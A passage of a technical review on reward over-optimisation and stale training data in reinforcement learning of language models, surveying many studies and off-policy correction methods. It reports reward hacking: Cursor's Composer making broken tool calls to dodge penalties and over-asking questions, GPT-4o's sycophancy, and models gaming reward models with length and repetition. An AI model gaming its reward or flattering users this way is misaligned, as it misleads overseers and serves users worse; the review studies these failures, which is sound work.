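The formula is a fitted curve, and it fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. The evidence for the best-of-n version, R(d) = d(α − βd), is stronger in one respect, because the team chose its form using up to 1,000 responses per prompt and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

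The gold model is also only a substitute for people. In one example, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The gold model scored "A sponge" at 0.48, but scored an answer about potholes, which the proxy had picked out of 30,000 responses, at 0.55. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it doesn't capture any further difference between the gold model and human intentions.

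### How much training a set of feedback can support

More feedback makes a better proxy, so it should allow training to go further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much further. In their theory, the quality of possible responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the feedback consists of M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, then

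gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit has two parts because either the allowed movement, K, or the number of comparisons, M, can restrict the gain. When n is large, the best of n normally distributed values is about σ√(2 log n) above average. Always choosing the best of n responses moves the policy by roughly log n nats, so a movement of K nats gains about σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the feedback cannot identify anything better than the best of those.

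Suppose one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt. With 1,000 comparisons, the attainable gain is at most about 2.5σ, and moving the policy by more than 3.0 nats cannot increase it. With a million comparisons, the maximum gain is about 4.5σ, and movement is useful up to about 9.9 nats. A thousand times as much feedback therefore raises the maximum gain by only 80%. Doubling the feedback never adds more than about 0.7 nats of useful movement.

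Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%. This is strong evidence that the highest score grows very slowly with M, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain.

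Growth was also logarithmic with noisy feedback, although the fit was slightly worse. To add the noise, the team generated random labels that were more reliable when the two responses differed more in quality, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The upper limit in the theory is the same with and without this noise, but more comparisons may be needed with noisy feedback before the gain approaches the predicted pattern.

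Feedback can be very noisy and still useful, but a fixed amount of it supports only a limited change in the model. Beyond that limit, further training can raise the proxy score without improving the model, and may make it worse. The noise in these tests was random, so the result does not cover model habits that users consistently overrate.

The limit in nats doesn't transfer directly to a live training loop. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. The theory also assumes that nobody chooses the comparisons based on earlier results, but a live loop keeps collecting reactions to the model's newest behaviour.

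### Two reward hacks in Composer

Composer made broken tool calls and asked too many clarifying questions because of a faulty proxy, in training that Cursor describes as on-policy or nearly so. Tool calls are commands to read files or run programs. Cursor's pipeline discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on a task it would probably fail.

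Training can strengthen a behaviour that never appeared in the training data. Jackson and colleagues don't give the mathematics, but a simple case shows how. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline is the average reward over all tasks, 0.7. On a hard task with a 20% success rate, valid attempts have an average advantage of −0.5, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so broken calls become more likely. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, the average advantage is +0.2 and the opposite happens. The model ends up breaking its calls mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

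Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the simple case, a broken call that earns 0 has an advantage of −0.7, which is lower than the −0.5 of a genuine attempt, so training now favours the attempt. Using a separate baseline for each task would also have stopped training from pushing the model towards broken calls on average, though this is rarely possible with live traffic.

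Discarding examples can also make the training data off-policy, even if the current model generated every rollout. When the pipeline removes rollouts because of what the model did, the rest are no longer a fair sample of its behaviour.

Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were useful, since Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid risky edits never reversed, and the editing rate kept falling. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

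Fresh data can reverse an overshoot caused by old data, but Composer's habit of asking questions came from the reward itself. The reward favoured questions however common they became, so only a change to it could stop the trend.

Both cases show that nearly fresh data is not enough to prevent reward hacking, but they do not show whether fresh data makes it more or less likely.

### Fresh rollouts and fresh judgements

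A fresh rollout is a new response from the current model, and a fresh judgement is a new assessment of that response by the people the model is meant to serve. A frozen reward model can score any number of fresh rollouts without providing a fresh judgement, because its scores are based on what people thought of earlier responses.

*Cooper* (2025) shows the difference on maths problems. With a frozen reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on a separate test fell from 58% to below 52%. With a reward model updated alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Updating the reward model prevented the loss but hardly improved on the best accuracy reached with the frozen one.

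Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found a similar split on tasks without a single correct answer. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on short stories, using a frozen reward model based on human preferences for each task. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but performance on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories.

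The trained models became repetitive. About 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start of training, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Opening with "Okay" is harmless in a single reply, so a reward model that scores each reply separately is unlikely to penalise it. The team also tried training on conversations of up to four replies, so that the reward model's input would include the repetition, but the benchmark score still fell.

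The rollouts in these runs could be up to eight updates old, so staleness may have contributed, but it doesn't easily explain the pattern. If the model had merely overshot a sound objective, the reward on its new responses would have fallen too.

### Retraining the reward model

Collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model is the obvious remedy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round covers d/k and the total gain is

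k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gain at distance d. The peak becomes k times as far away and k times as high. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, two rounds would raise the best gain from 1.8 to 3.6. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds became too short.

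In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), again with a gold model in place of people. In each round, the latest policy generated responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared them, and the team trained a new reward model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. In later rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. But the improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

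The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version each round. When training instead continued from the latest policy, the policy could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

This could matter for Cursor, whose loop updates the current model instead of restarting. But the comparison is loose, because Wolf and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps between reward models. In a loop that collects new reactions every few hours, a bad habit has much less time to become established.

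Retraining a reward model on known exploits may lead to new ones. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons to their counselling reward model's original 30,000, each favouring a good response over one that showed a habit they had identified. They then trained a new policy against the corrected model. The reward model's score for the policy rose while the policy's benchmark score eventually fell, as before, but mostly because of different habits. The reward model's accuracy on a standard test had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so that test gave little indication of how easily training could exploit the model.

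Their main method changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a second language model examines recent responses and can propose a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to reward. With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended slightly lower, at 3.80, compared with 3.37 without them. The method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared.

Updating the judge does not guarantee that it stays reliable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the policy and the evaluator may converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. It also reports that systems that generate all their own rewards often fail to develop a reliable judge, so they still need human preferences.

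### When users approve of a worse model

Even fresh human judgements can be a faulty proxy for model quality. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

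OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the update's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the problem. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

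Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were a poor check on the reward because they relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI's measures in such tests included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people enjoy flattery, it raises both the training reward and the test result. A larger test would have measured this preference more precisely but would not have shown that it was a bad guide. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term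 satisfaction.

The case is good evidence that people can approve of each response and still end up with a model that serves them less well. It doesn't show that fresh data or live feedback caused the failure, because OpenAI does not say how old the rollouts were or how it turned the ratings into rewards.

### What users notice and what they miss

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no check outside the benchmark. Users who are trying to finish their work will object, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They also acknowledge that live training creates more opportunities for hacking, because every step from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a flaw.

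The argument is convincing for failures that users can see. A broken tool call leaves the task unfinished, and a developer who wanted an edit will notice an unnecessary question. But users' reactions did not correct either of Composer's hacks automatically. In both cases, the reward calculation failed to count the bad outcome, and Cursor's engineers had to change the calculation. The post says monitoring revealed the fall in edits but doesn't say how the team found the broken calls.

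Jackson and colleagues also write that raising the reward improves the model by definition "if our reward truly captures what users want". That condition is difficult to meet, since an edit can remain in a codebase either because it is good or because nobody has examined it. A developer may not discover a security flaw, or a test that checks nothing, until weeks later. Gao and colleagues mention an older case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

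A delay between a bug's introduction and its discovery can reverse the sign of the reward. Suppose a shortcut makes a coding agent faster and raises immediate approval by 0.02 per session, but introduces a bug in 5% of sessions. Each bug reduces the benefit to the user by 1, on the same scale, so the shortcut's true effect is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03. If users find only a fifth of the bugs before the system records their reactions, the measured effect is 0.02 − 0.01 = +0.01. Training would strengthen the shortcut, and an A/B test based on the same early reactions would show an improvement. The measured effect becomes negative only if users find more than two fifths of the bugs in time.

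Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. These later judgements should catch more of the hidden bugs, but there would be fewer of them to average over.

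## Experiments that compare fresh data with older data

A model trained on older data may score lower than one trained on fresh data for two reasons. Older data may only slow learning, in which case more training would close the gap. Or it may lower the model's true quality at a given distance from its starting point. Only the second reason would support the claim that older data makes over-optimisation worse.

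Researchers can plot true quality against the KL divergence from the starting model to tell whether older data has slowed training or reduced quality at a given divergence. Suppose that after 1,000 updates, a model trained on fresh data wins 70% of comparisons at 20 nats, while one trained on older data wins 60% at 10 nats. If the first model also won 60% when it passed 10 nats, both models are on the same curve and the second has only moved less far along it. If the first model won 66% at 10 nats, the older data has reduced quality. The plot can miss a brief overshoot that training reverses before the next measurement.

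### Online against offline sampling

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, made this comparison on four public preference datasets. Two covered helpful and harmless replies, one covered summaries, and one came from Chat Arena, where people compare chatbots side by side. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold model provided the preference labels in place of people. This model had 11 billion parameters and relabelled every pair of responses. The policies had 770 million parameters.

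In the offline runs, the policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, the team first trained a proxy preference model on the same pairs. The current policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, and the proxy chose the winner. Both kinds of run used the same loss:

(β × (winner's log-ratio − loser's log-ratio) − ½)²

A response's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy. The constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. With β = 0.1, the team's usual setting, the loss is lowest when the winner's log-ratio is 5 nats above the loser's, at which point training has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser by about 148.

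The team measured true quality as the share of 2,048 prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to that of a fixed reference policy. In both kinds of run, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At equal divergence, the online runs generally had a higher win rate. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by a wider margin for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two.

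Poor tuning of the offline runs is an unlikely explanation, because the team tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but only one combination online.

The online runs also received no extra judgements from the gold model, because the proxy was trained only on the same pairs. Fresh rollouts with old judgements raised the curve but did not prevent its eventual decline. However, the offline responses did not come from earlier versions of the policy being trained, so the two kinds of run differed in more than the age of their data.

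### Why the offline runs did worse

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online runs did better simply because they covered a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, since the starting weights and the data are the same. Training on them in random order worked little better than training on ordinary offline data, except on Chat Arena, where it came much closer to the online result.

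This is the team's most useful evidence on staleness, because the responses and labels stayed the same and only their timing changed. In a run of 4,000 updates, random order moves a batch by about 1,300 updates on average. The team also tried lighter shuffling. A small amount barely changed the curve, but beyond some point, more shuffling lowered the win rate at a given KL divergence.

A large mismatch between the data and the learner can therefore reduce quality at equal divergence, as the claim about over-optimisation requires. However, shuffling the data differs slightly from letting it age, because shuffling also gives the learner responses from later versions of the policy, which a real system with a delay cannot do.

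Low-quality offline responses do not explain the gap either. The team generated new pairs with the final online policy, which had a high win rate but was far from the starting policy, and labelled them with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs for 20,000 updates barely improved on the starting policy.

The proxy's greater accuracy at telling good responses from bad ones does not seem to explain why the online policies did better. A policy trained with this loss can also pick the better of two responses, by comparing their log-ratios. Offline policies were right on up to about 70% of their training pairs, and the proxies on about 70% to 90%. But among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The online policies wrote better responses even though they were right less than half the time on the same pairs.

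The results changed somewhat when the team replaced the loss with ordinary supervised training on the winning response. Offline training then did as well as online training on Chat Arena, or slightly better. The gap remained on the other datasets in this test, but shuffled online data did about as well as online data in its original order. Wider coverage may therefore explain more of the gap with this simpler loss.

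Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, did better overall but did not eliminate the gap. On two of three tasks, the disadvantage of shuffled data shrank considerably as the policy grew. The disadvantage of ordinary offline data shrank more slowly.

Data from near the starting policy did help. Pairs with one response from the starting policy and one from the online policy after 800 updates worked better than pairs with responses from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 updates. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first set is closer to on-policy early in training, so the policy can at least take a sound first step.

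### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Offline training can over-optimise even without a separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train directly on preference pairs. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the winner's log-ratio relative to the loser's. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

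GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so the decline did not require training on the same pairs repeatedly. The smallest models over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest hardly over-optimised with one of the three methods.

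Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that very different policies can have the same loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two comparisons of the first two, with opposite winners. If the starting model gives those two equal probability, a policy that chooses them 50% of the time each has the same loss as one that chooses them 1% each and the third response 98% of the time, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. No comparison includes the third response, so the loss is the same even if that response is terrible.

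With on-policy sampling, a model that drifted towards the third response would soon generate it, and the scoring rule would assign it a score. This is a good reason to expect fresh data to help. But the team ran no online training, so the experiments do not show how much of the decline fresh data would have prevented.

### From one update per round to sixty-four

A fixed dataset is an extreme case of older data, whereas a live system usually has a much shorter delay between generating data and training on it. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) increased this delay in stages in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model to judge true quality and a smaller, fixed reward model for training.

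In each round, the policy generated N mini-batches of 512 responses, and the trainer then took one update on each. By the last update of the round, the responses were N − 1 updates old. Every run had 256 updates, so the policy generated new responses 256 times with N = 1 and four times with N = 64.

With PPO, the win rate after the same number of updates fell gradually as N rose, with almost no difference between N = 1 and N = 2. But when the team plotted the win rate against the distance from the starting model, the runs for all values of N followed the same general curve, and the staler runs had moved less far along it.

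These results qualify Cursor's claim. Staleness made PPO less effective in these runs but did not make the model worse at a given distance from its starting point. A team that saw only the final scores might blame over-optimisation when the model needed more training.

PPO's clipping may be part of the reason. It stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability has moved far enough from its value under the behaviour policy, which limits how much one batch can strengthen a habit. The frozen-gradient model of overshoot does not include this limit.

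This evidence has three weaknesses. The policy had only 410 million parameters. As a substitute for KL divergence, the team measured how improbable the trained model's summaries were under the starting model. The runs with older data also covered less of the curve, so they provide little evidence about what would happen beyond the peak.

Of the methods tested, online DPO, which trains on pairs of responses generated by the policy and ranked by the reward model, tolerated stale data best. It was the only method that learned reasonably well at N = 64. Supervised training on the better of two responses was much less robust, so sampling two responses does not by itself explain online DPO's advantage. The team suggests that the reason may be that DPO's loss compares the two responses directly.

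Larger policies were also less affected by stale data. With Online DPO, the 410-million-parameter policy finished far from the best result at N = 16 and N = 32, while the 2.8-billion-parameter policy came close to it even at N = 64. Larger reward models reduced over-optimisation, since policies trained with them reached the same win rate at a smaller distance from the starting model, but they did not improve the stale runs relative to the fresh ones.

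In one experiment, the team took two or three updates on each mini-batch instead of one, and this did change the relationship between win rate and distance from the starting policy. The two smaller models reached a higher win rate from the same number of responses, but models of all sizes ended further from the starting policy at the same win rate. Cursor's claim predicts this pattern, although here the cause was repeated use of the same responses rather than a long delay.

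Training on the best and worst of four responses instead of just two also increased drift. It sped up learning without making the data staler, so stronger updates can cause extra drift on their own.

Training on data that was one update old showed little sign of harm. An 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot trained with Online DPO won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses, whether generation and training took turns or ran simultaneously. Running them simultaneously took 38% less time.

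### Semi-online training of a newer model

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested longer delays on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. They used DPO and copied the latest weights to the generating machines once every *s* updates. They based the reward on whether the final answer was correct for maths problems, and on a reward model's score for ordinary user requests.

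The table gives accuracy on the Math500 competition problems and scores on two tests of instruction following, AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o).

| Updates between weight transfers | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| No transfers (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
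| 5 | Not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

On maths, transferring the weights every 100 updates worked as well as transferring them after every update, and both clearly beat offline training. On instruction following, delays of 5 and 10 updates came close to fully online training on AlpacaEval, but a delay of 10 lowered the Arena-Hard score by about seven points. A delay of 100 made training too unstable with the settings used for instruction following.

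These results suggest that refreshing the data occasionally gives most of the benefit of fresh data, at least with DPO. They do not settle the question about over-optimisation, because the main comparisons do not match the models by KL divergence. For instruction following, the team also chose the best checkpoint from each run by length-adjusted reward, which hides any later decline that would indicate over-optimisation.

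The team did see one form of reward hacking. The reward model favoured long answers, and responses generally grew longer during both online and semi-online training. Fresh data did not prevent this, and the team does not report whether the older data made it worse.

Lanchantin and colleagues used GRPO only with on-policy data, so their evidence that training can tolerate stale data does not cover GRPO. *BAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO became less stable as its data grew older. The model's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, fell faster, and clipping affected more tokens. A loss of variety could make over-optimisation more likely, but this comparison does not measure quality at equal KL divergence either.

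### Drift and forgetting

On-policy training may also help a model learn a task without moving far from its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost more as they improved on the new task.

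To find the cause, the team compared four methods on the science questions. Two were on-policy, learning from the model's own current answers, and two learned from fixed data. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers, which made little difference. Both on-policy methods reached the same task score as the fixed-data methods with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model, and they forgot less.

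The smaller divergence has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model can solve a problem in three ways, which it uses 20%, 4% and 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. Training only on its successful attempts moves the model towards using the three methods 80%, 16% and 4% of the time. That policy's KL divergence from the starting model is log 4, or about 1.4 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. Training on supervised answers that all use the third method would lead to a policy with the same success rate but a divergence of 4.6 nats.

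Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one, among those the model can represent. But a model can also stay close to its starting policy without fresh data. In a small image-classification experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise divergence from the starting policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

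The team did not study online training with off-policy data, which is the case that matters for Cursor. Rollouts from a slightly older version of the same model should be much less of a problem than answers from an unrelated source. Such rollouts may also pull the learner back towards its starting point, as unweighted updates sometimes do.

On-policy training does not always protect other abilities. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model fully online on user requests alone, its Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. That run used a reward model to score answers rather than checking whether they were correct, which may explain why it did more damage than the GRPO runs in *RL's Razor*.

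### Reward hacking at different data ages

The most direct way to test Cursor's concern would be to train copies of one model on a reward with a known loophole, vary only the age of the rollouts, and compare how often each copy used the loophole at the same KL divergence. A brief literature search found no such experiment.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) is fairly close to the subject, but it varies the strength of a penalty rather than the age of the data. Models were first trained offline with DPO, using a weak, medium or strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then trained further online. A measure of the damage from reward hacking was 31.1 with the weak penalty, 43.0 with the medium one and 145.8 with the strong one. Cautious offline training may therefore make later hacking worse, but this does not show that older data does.

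The proposed explanation is also doubtful. The paper argues that a strong penalty leads to responses unlike the reward model's training data, but by its own measurements these responses were slightly closer to that data.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses old judgements rather than old rollouts. If both become outdated in the same comparison, the results cannot show which one caused the harm.

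### Errors that can look like effects of staleness

Small mistakes can also produce a convincing but false result. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) describes four mistakes he made when comparing his new method with two standard ways of handling stale data. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, and his method at first appeared to win in every test.

The first mistake was in PPO's importance ratio. The program compared the learner's probabilities with those the learner had calculated just before the update, instead of those recorded when the older version generated the response. Each batch had only one update, so the two sets of probabilities were identical, every ratio was exactly 1, and clipping never took effect. The supposed PPO runs were therefore GRPO without correction for stale data.

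When the generating model received new weights only every 96 updates, these runs peaked at 73% to 74% accuracy and then fell below 30%. Runs with importance weights computed from the recorded probabilities and capped at 2 ended at 76% to 79%. Without the check, Pan would have concluded that PPO's correction fails on old data, even though the correction was never active.

A second mistake affected a system meant to train on batches 32 updates old. Until enough batches had accumulated, it kept training on the first one, so the first 33 updates all used the same 48 responses. The logs looked normal because the recorded age rose from 0 to 32 as planned. In runs with capped importance weights, the reward later fell to zero.

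When Pan gave every update a new batch but kept the same schedule of data ages, the runs learned steadily and reached about 68% accuracy. The failure had therefore come from repeating the batch rather than from staleness alone. Noukhovitch and colleagues' extra updates on each mini-batch also show why experiments should vary data reuse and data age separately.

The other two mistakes were less serious. A script did not pass on the setting for the order of the training data, so three runs of one standard method used the same order while its competitors used three different orders. Correcting this reduced the new method's average lead, across all its variants, to 0.9 points. Two variants of the new method also used a different formula from the one in the written description, which changed what the comparison between them meant.

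Stale data still affected the results after Pan corrected the mistakes. Uncorrected GRPO ended at 74% to 78% when the generating model received new weights every 64 updates, but at 10% to 28% when it received them every 96. This looks more like collapse than gradual over-optimisation. Both intervals are far beyond the stability boundary that Song and colleagues found for their Llama models, so that boundary does not apply to every training set-up.

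Pan recommends checking which policy supplied the recorded probabilities, counting the distinct batches, and comparing runs that use the same data order. When Tang and colleagues replayed their online data, losing even one or two batches to a computing interruption made the learning curves diverge drastically, so they made sure the two data streams matched token for token.

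## Methods for learning from older data

Old data can be worth using even if the model learns a little less from it, because fresh data can be very slow to produce. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) mentions a coding set-up on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, in which generation can take more than 100 minutes and over 80 steps. A trainer that can use old data can keep working during that time and learn from the same rollout several times.

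Off-policy training is already common outside language models. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) points out that off-policy methods are often more efficient than on-policy ones such as PPO on robot control and video games. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that language models can also learn from old data with no loss of quality if the trainer handles it properly.

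### Limits on single ratios

A single large importance ratio can dominate an update, so most trainers limit the ratios in some way. PPO and GRPO use clipping. For each token, the objective is the smaller of these two products:

r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

Here r is the token's importance ratio and A is its advantage. The clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest endpoint. A common value of ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

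Suppose the current model is three times as likely as the older one to write a token, so r = 3. If the advantage is +1, the unclipped and clipped products are 3 and 1.2. PPO uses the smaller, 1.2, which stays the same when the model changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and the token gets no further reinforcement. If the advantage is −1, the products are −3 and −1.2. The smaller is now −3, so the trainer pushes the token down with a weight of 3. PPO's clipping doesn't limit this weight, so a ratio of 300 would give a weight of 300.

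Truncation lowers every ratio above a cap to that cap, whatever the sign of the advantage. Masking drops tokens, or whole responses, whose ratio falls outside a permitted range. The table shows the weight on the token's gradient when r = 3.

| Rule | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | +3 | −3 |
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0 | −3 |
| Truncation at 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Masking above 2 | 0 | 0 |

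Many caps are higher than 2. Huang and colleagues used 8 for whole responses, so a ratio of 3 would have passed unchanged.

PPO's clipping only partly limits overshoot, because it blocks only updates that would push a token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. Ritter and colleagues note that clipping has no effect on the first step if the model starts at the reference policy, because every ratio is then 1. A large first step can therefore move the model far outside the clipping range, and clipping will not bring it back.

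All these limits reduce noise but add some bias. Truncation and masking can weaken the evidence against a habit that has grown too strong, as in the example of clarifying questions.

Masking can also remove too much data. When Huang and colleagues trained on GSM8K with rollouts up to 12 updates old, one masking rule rejected every response. Training with other forms of masking and truncation eventually collapsed.

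Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the product of a response's token ratios with their geometric mean, which is much less noisy. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens that had each become 1% more likely, this reduces the weight from about 21,000 to 1.01. But unlike the product, the mean does not restore the right proportions between responses. Zheng, Zhao and Chen found that GSPO remained stable on very old data but learned less than GRPO did on fresh data.

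AReaL, an open system for asynchronous training, splits the ratio into two factors. The first compares a recent version of the learner with the version that generated the data, and the second compares the current learner with that recent version. AReaL clips only the second factor. For example, a ratio of 3 might be the product of 2.7 from earlier updates and 1.11 from the latest ones, and the trainer could then still reinforce the token. The first factor still multiplies the update by 2.7 unless the trainer caps it separately, so some of the noise remains.

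### When clipping becomes necessary

In December 2025, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team reported the largest study of these limits, which used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tested it on 90 competition problems with 32 attempts at each. They generated the rollouts at a lower numerical precision than they used for training, to make the mismatch large.

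With one update per batch, the simplest recipe was the most stable and gave the best results. It combined a plain policy gradient, using the group's average reward as the baseline, with a per-token importance ratio, truncated at 5, to correct for the numerical mismatch. Without that ratio, training soon collapsed. Dividing each response's gradient by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the score.

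The team then generated enough responses for two, four or eight updates at once, keeping 1,024 responses per update. The last update on each batch therefore used data that was one, three or seven updates old. Even with data this recent, stable training required both clipping and routing replay. Routing replay, which Cursor also uses, makes the trainer send each token through the same sub-networks as before. With two or four updates per batch, runs missing either one collapsed early.

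Replay can use the sub-networks chosen by the training software or those chosen by the inference engine. Using the training software's choices worked better with two updates per batch, but could not keep training stable at high staleness. The inference engine's choices worked better with four or eight updates.

Replay adds bias, because the trainer updates a model that differs slightly from the one that will generate the next responses. With one update per batch, replaying the inference engine's choices reduced the numerical mismatch but did not improve the score. Its benefit outweighed the bias only when the data was older.

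Once training was stable, the on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores. This is good evidence that slightly old data need not limit how well a model can do on maths problems with checkable answers. The study does not test data hundreds of updates old.

### Limits on the whole batch

Zheng, Zhao and Chen tested much older data and found that ordinary clipping was part of the problem. Each training step contained four updates, so the freshest data was zero to three updates old, while the stale data was 256 to 259 updates old. During the first 256 updates of a stale run, all the data came from the original model, though each batch was new.

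With a 32-billion-parameter model, clipping affected 0.05% of tokens on fresh data and 1.22% on stale data. The tokens clipped on stale data tended to be those where the model's prediction was uncertain, such as "Thus" or "verify" at the start of a reasoning step. Without clipping, the model learned much faster from the same stale data, sometimes as fast as from fresh data, but then collapsed. The stale rollouts must therefore have contained plenty of useful information, at least early in training.

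Their method, Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO), limits the average squared log-ratio of a batch:

M₂ = average of (log r)²

Squaring the log-ratios prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. If one token has a ratio of 2 and another has a ratio of 1/2, their log-ratios average zero, but the squared log-ratios average 0.48. When the average square, M₂, exceeds 0.04, the trainer masks the tokens with the largest squares until the average of the rest falls below 0.04.

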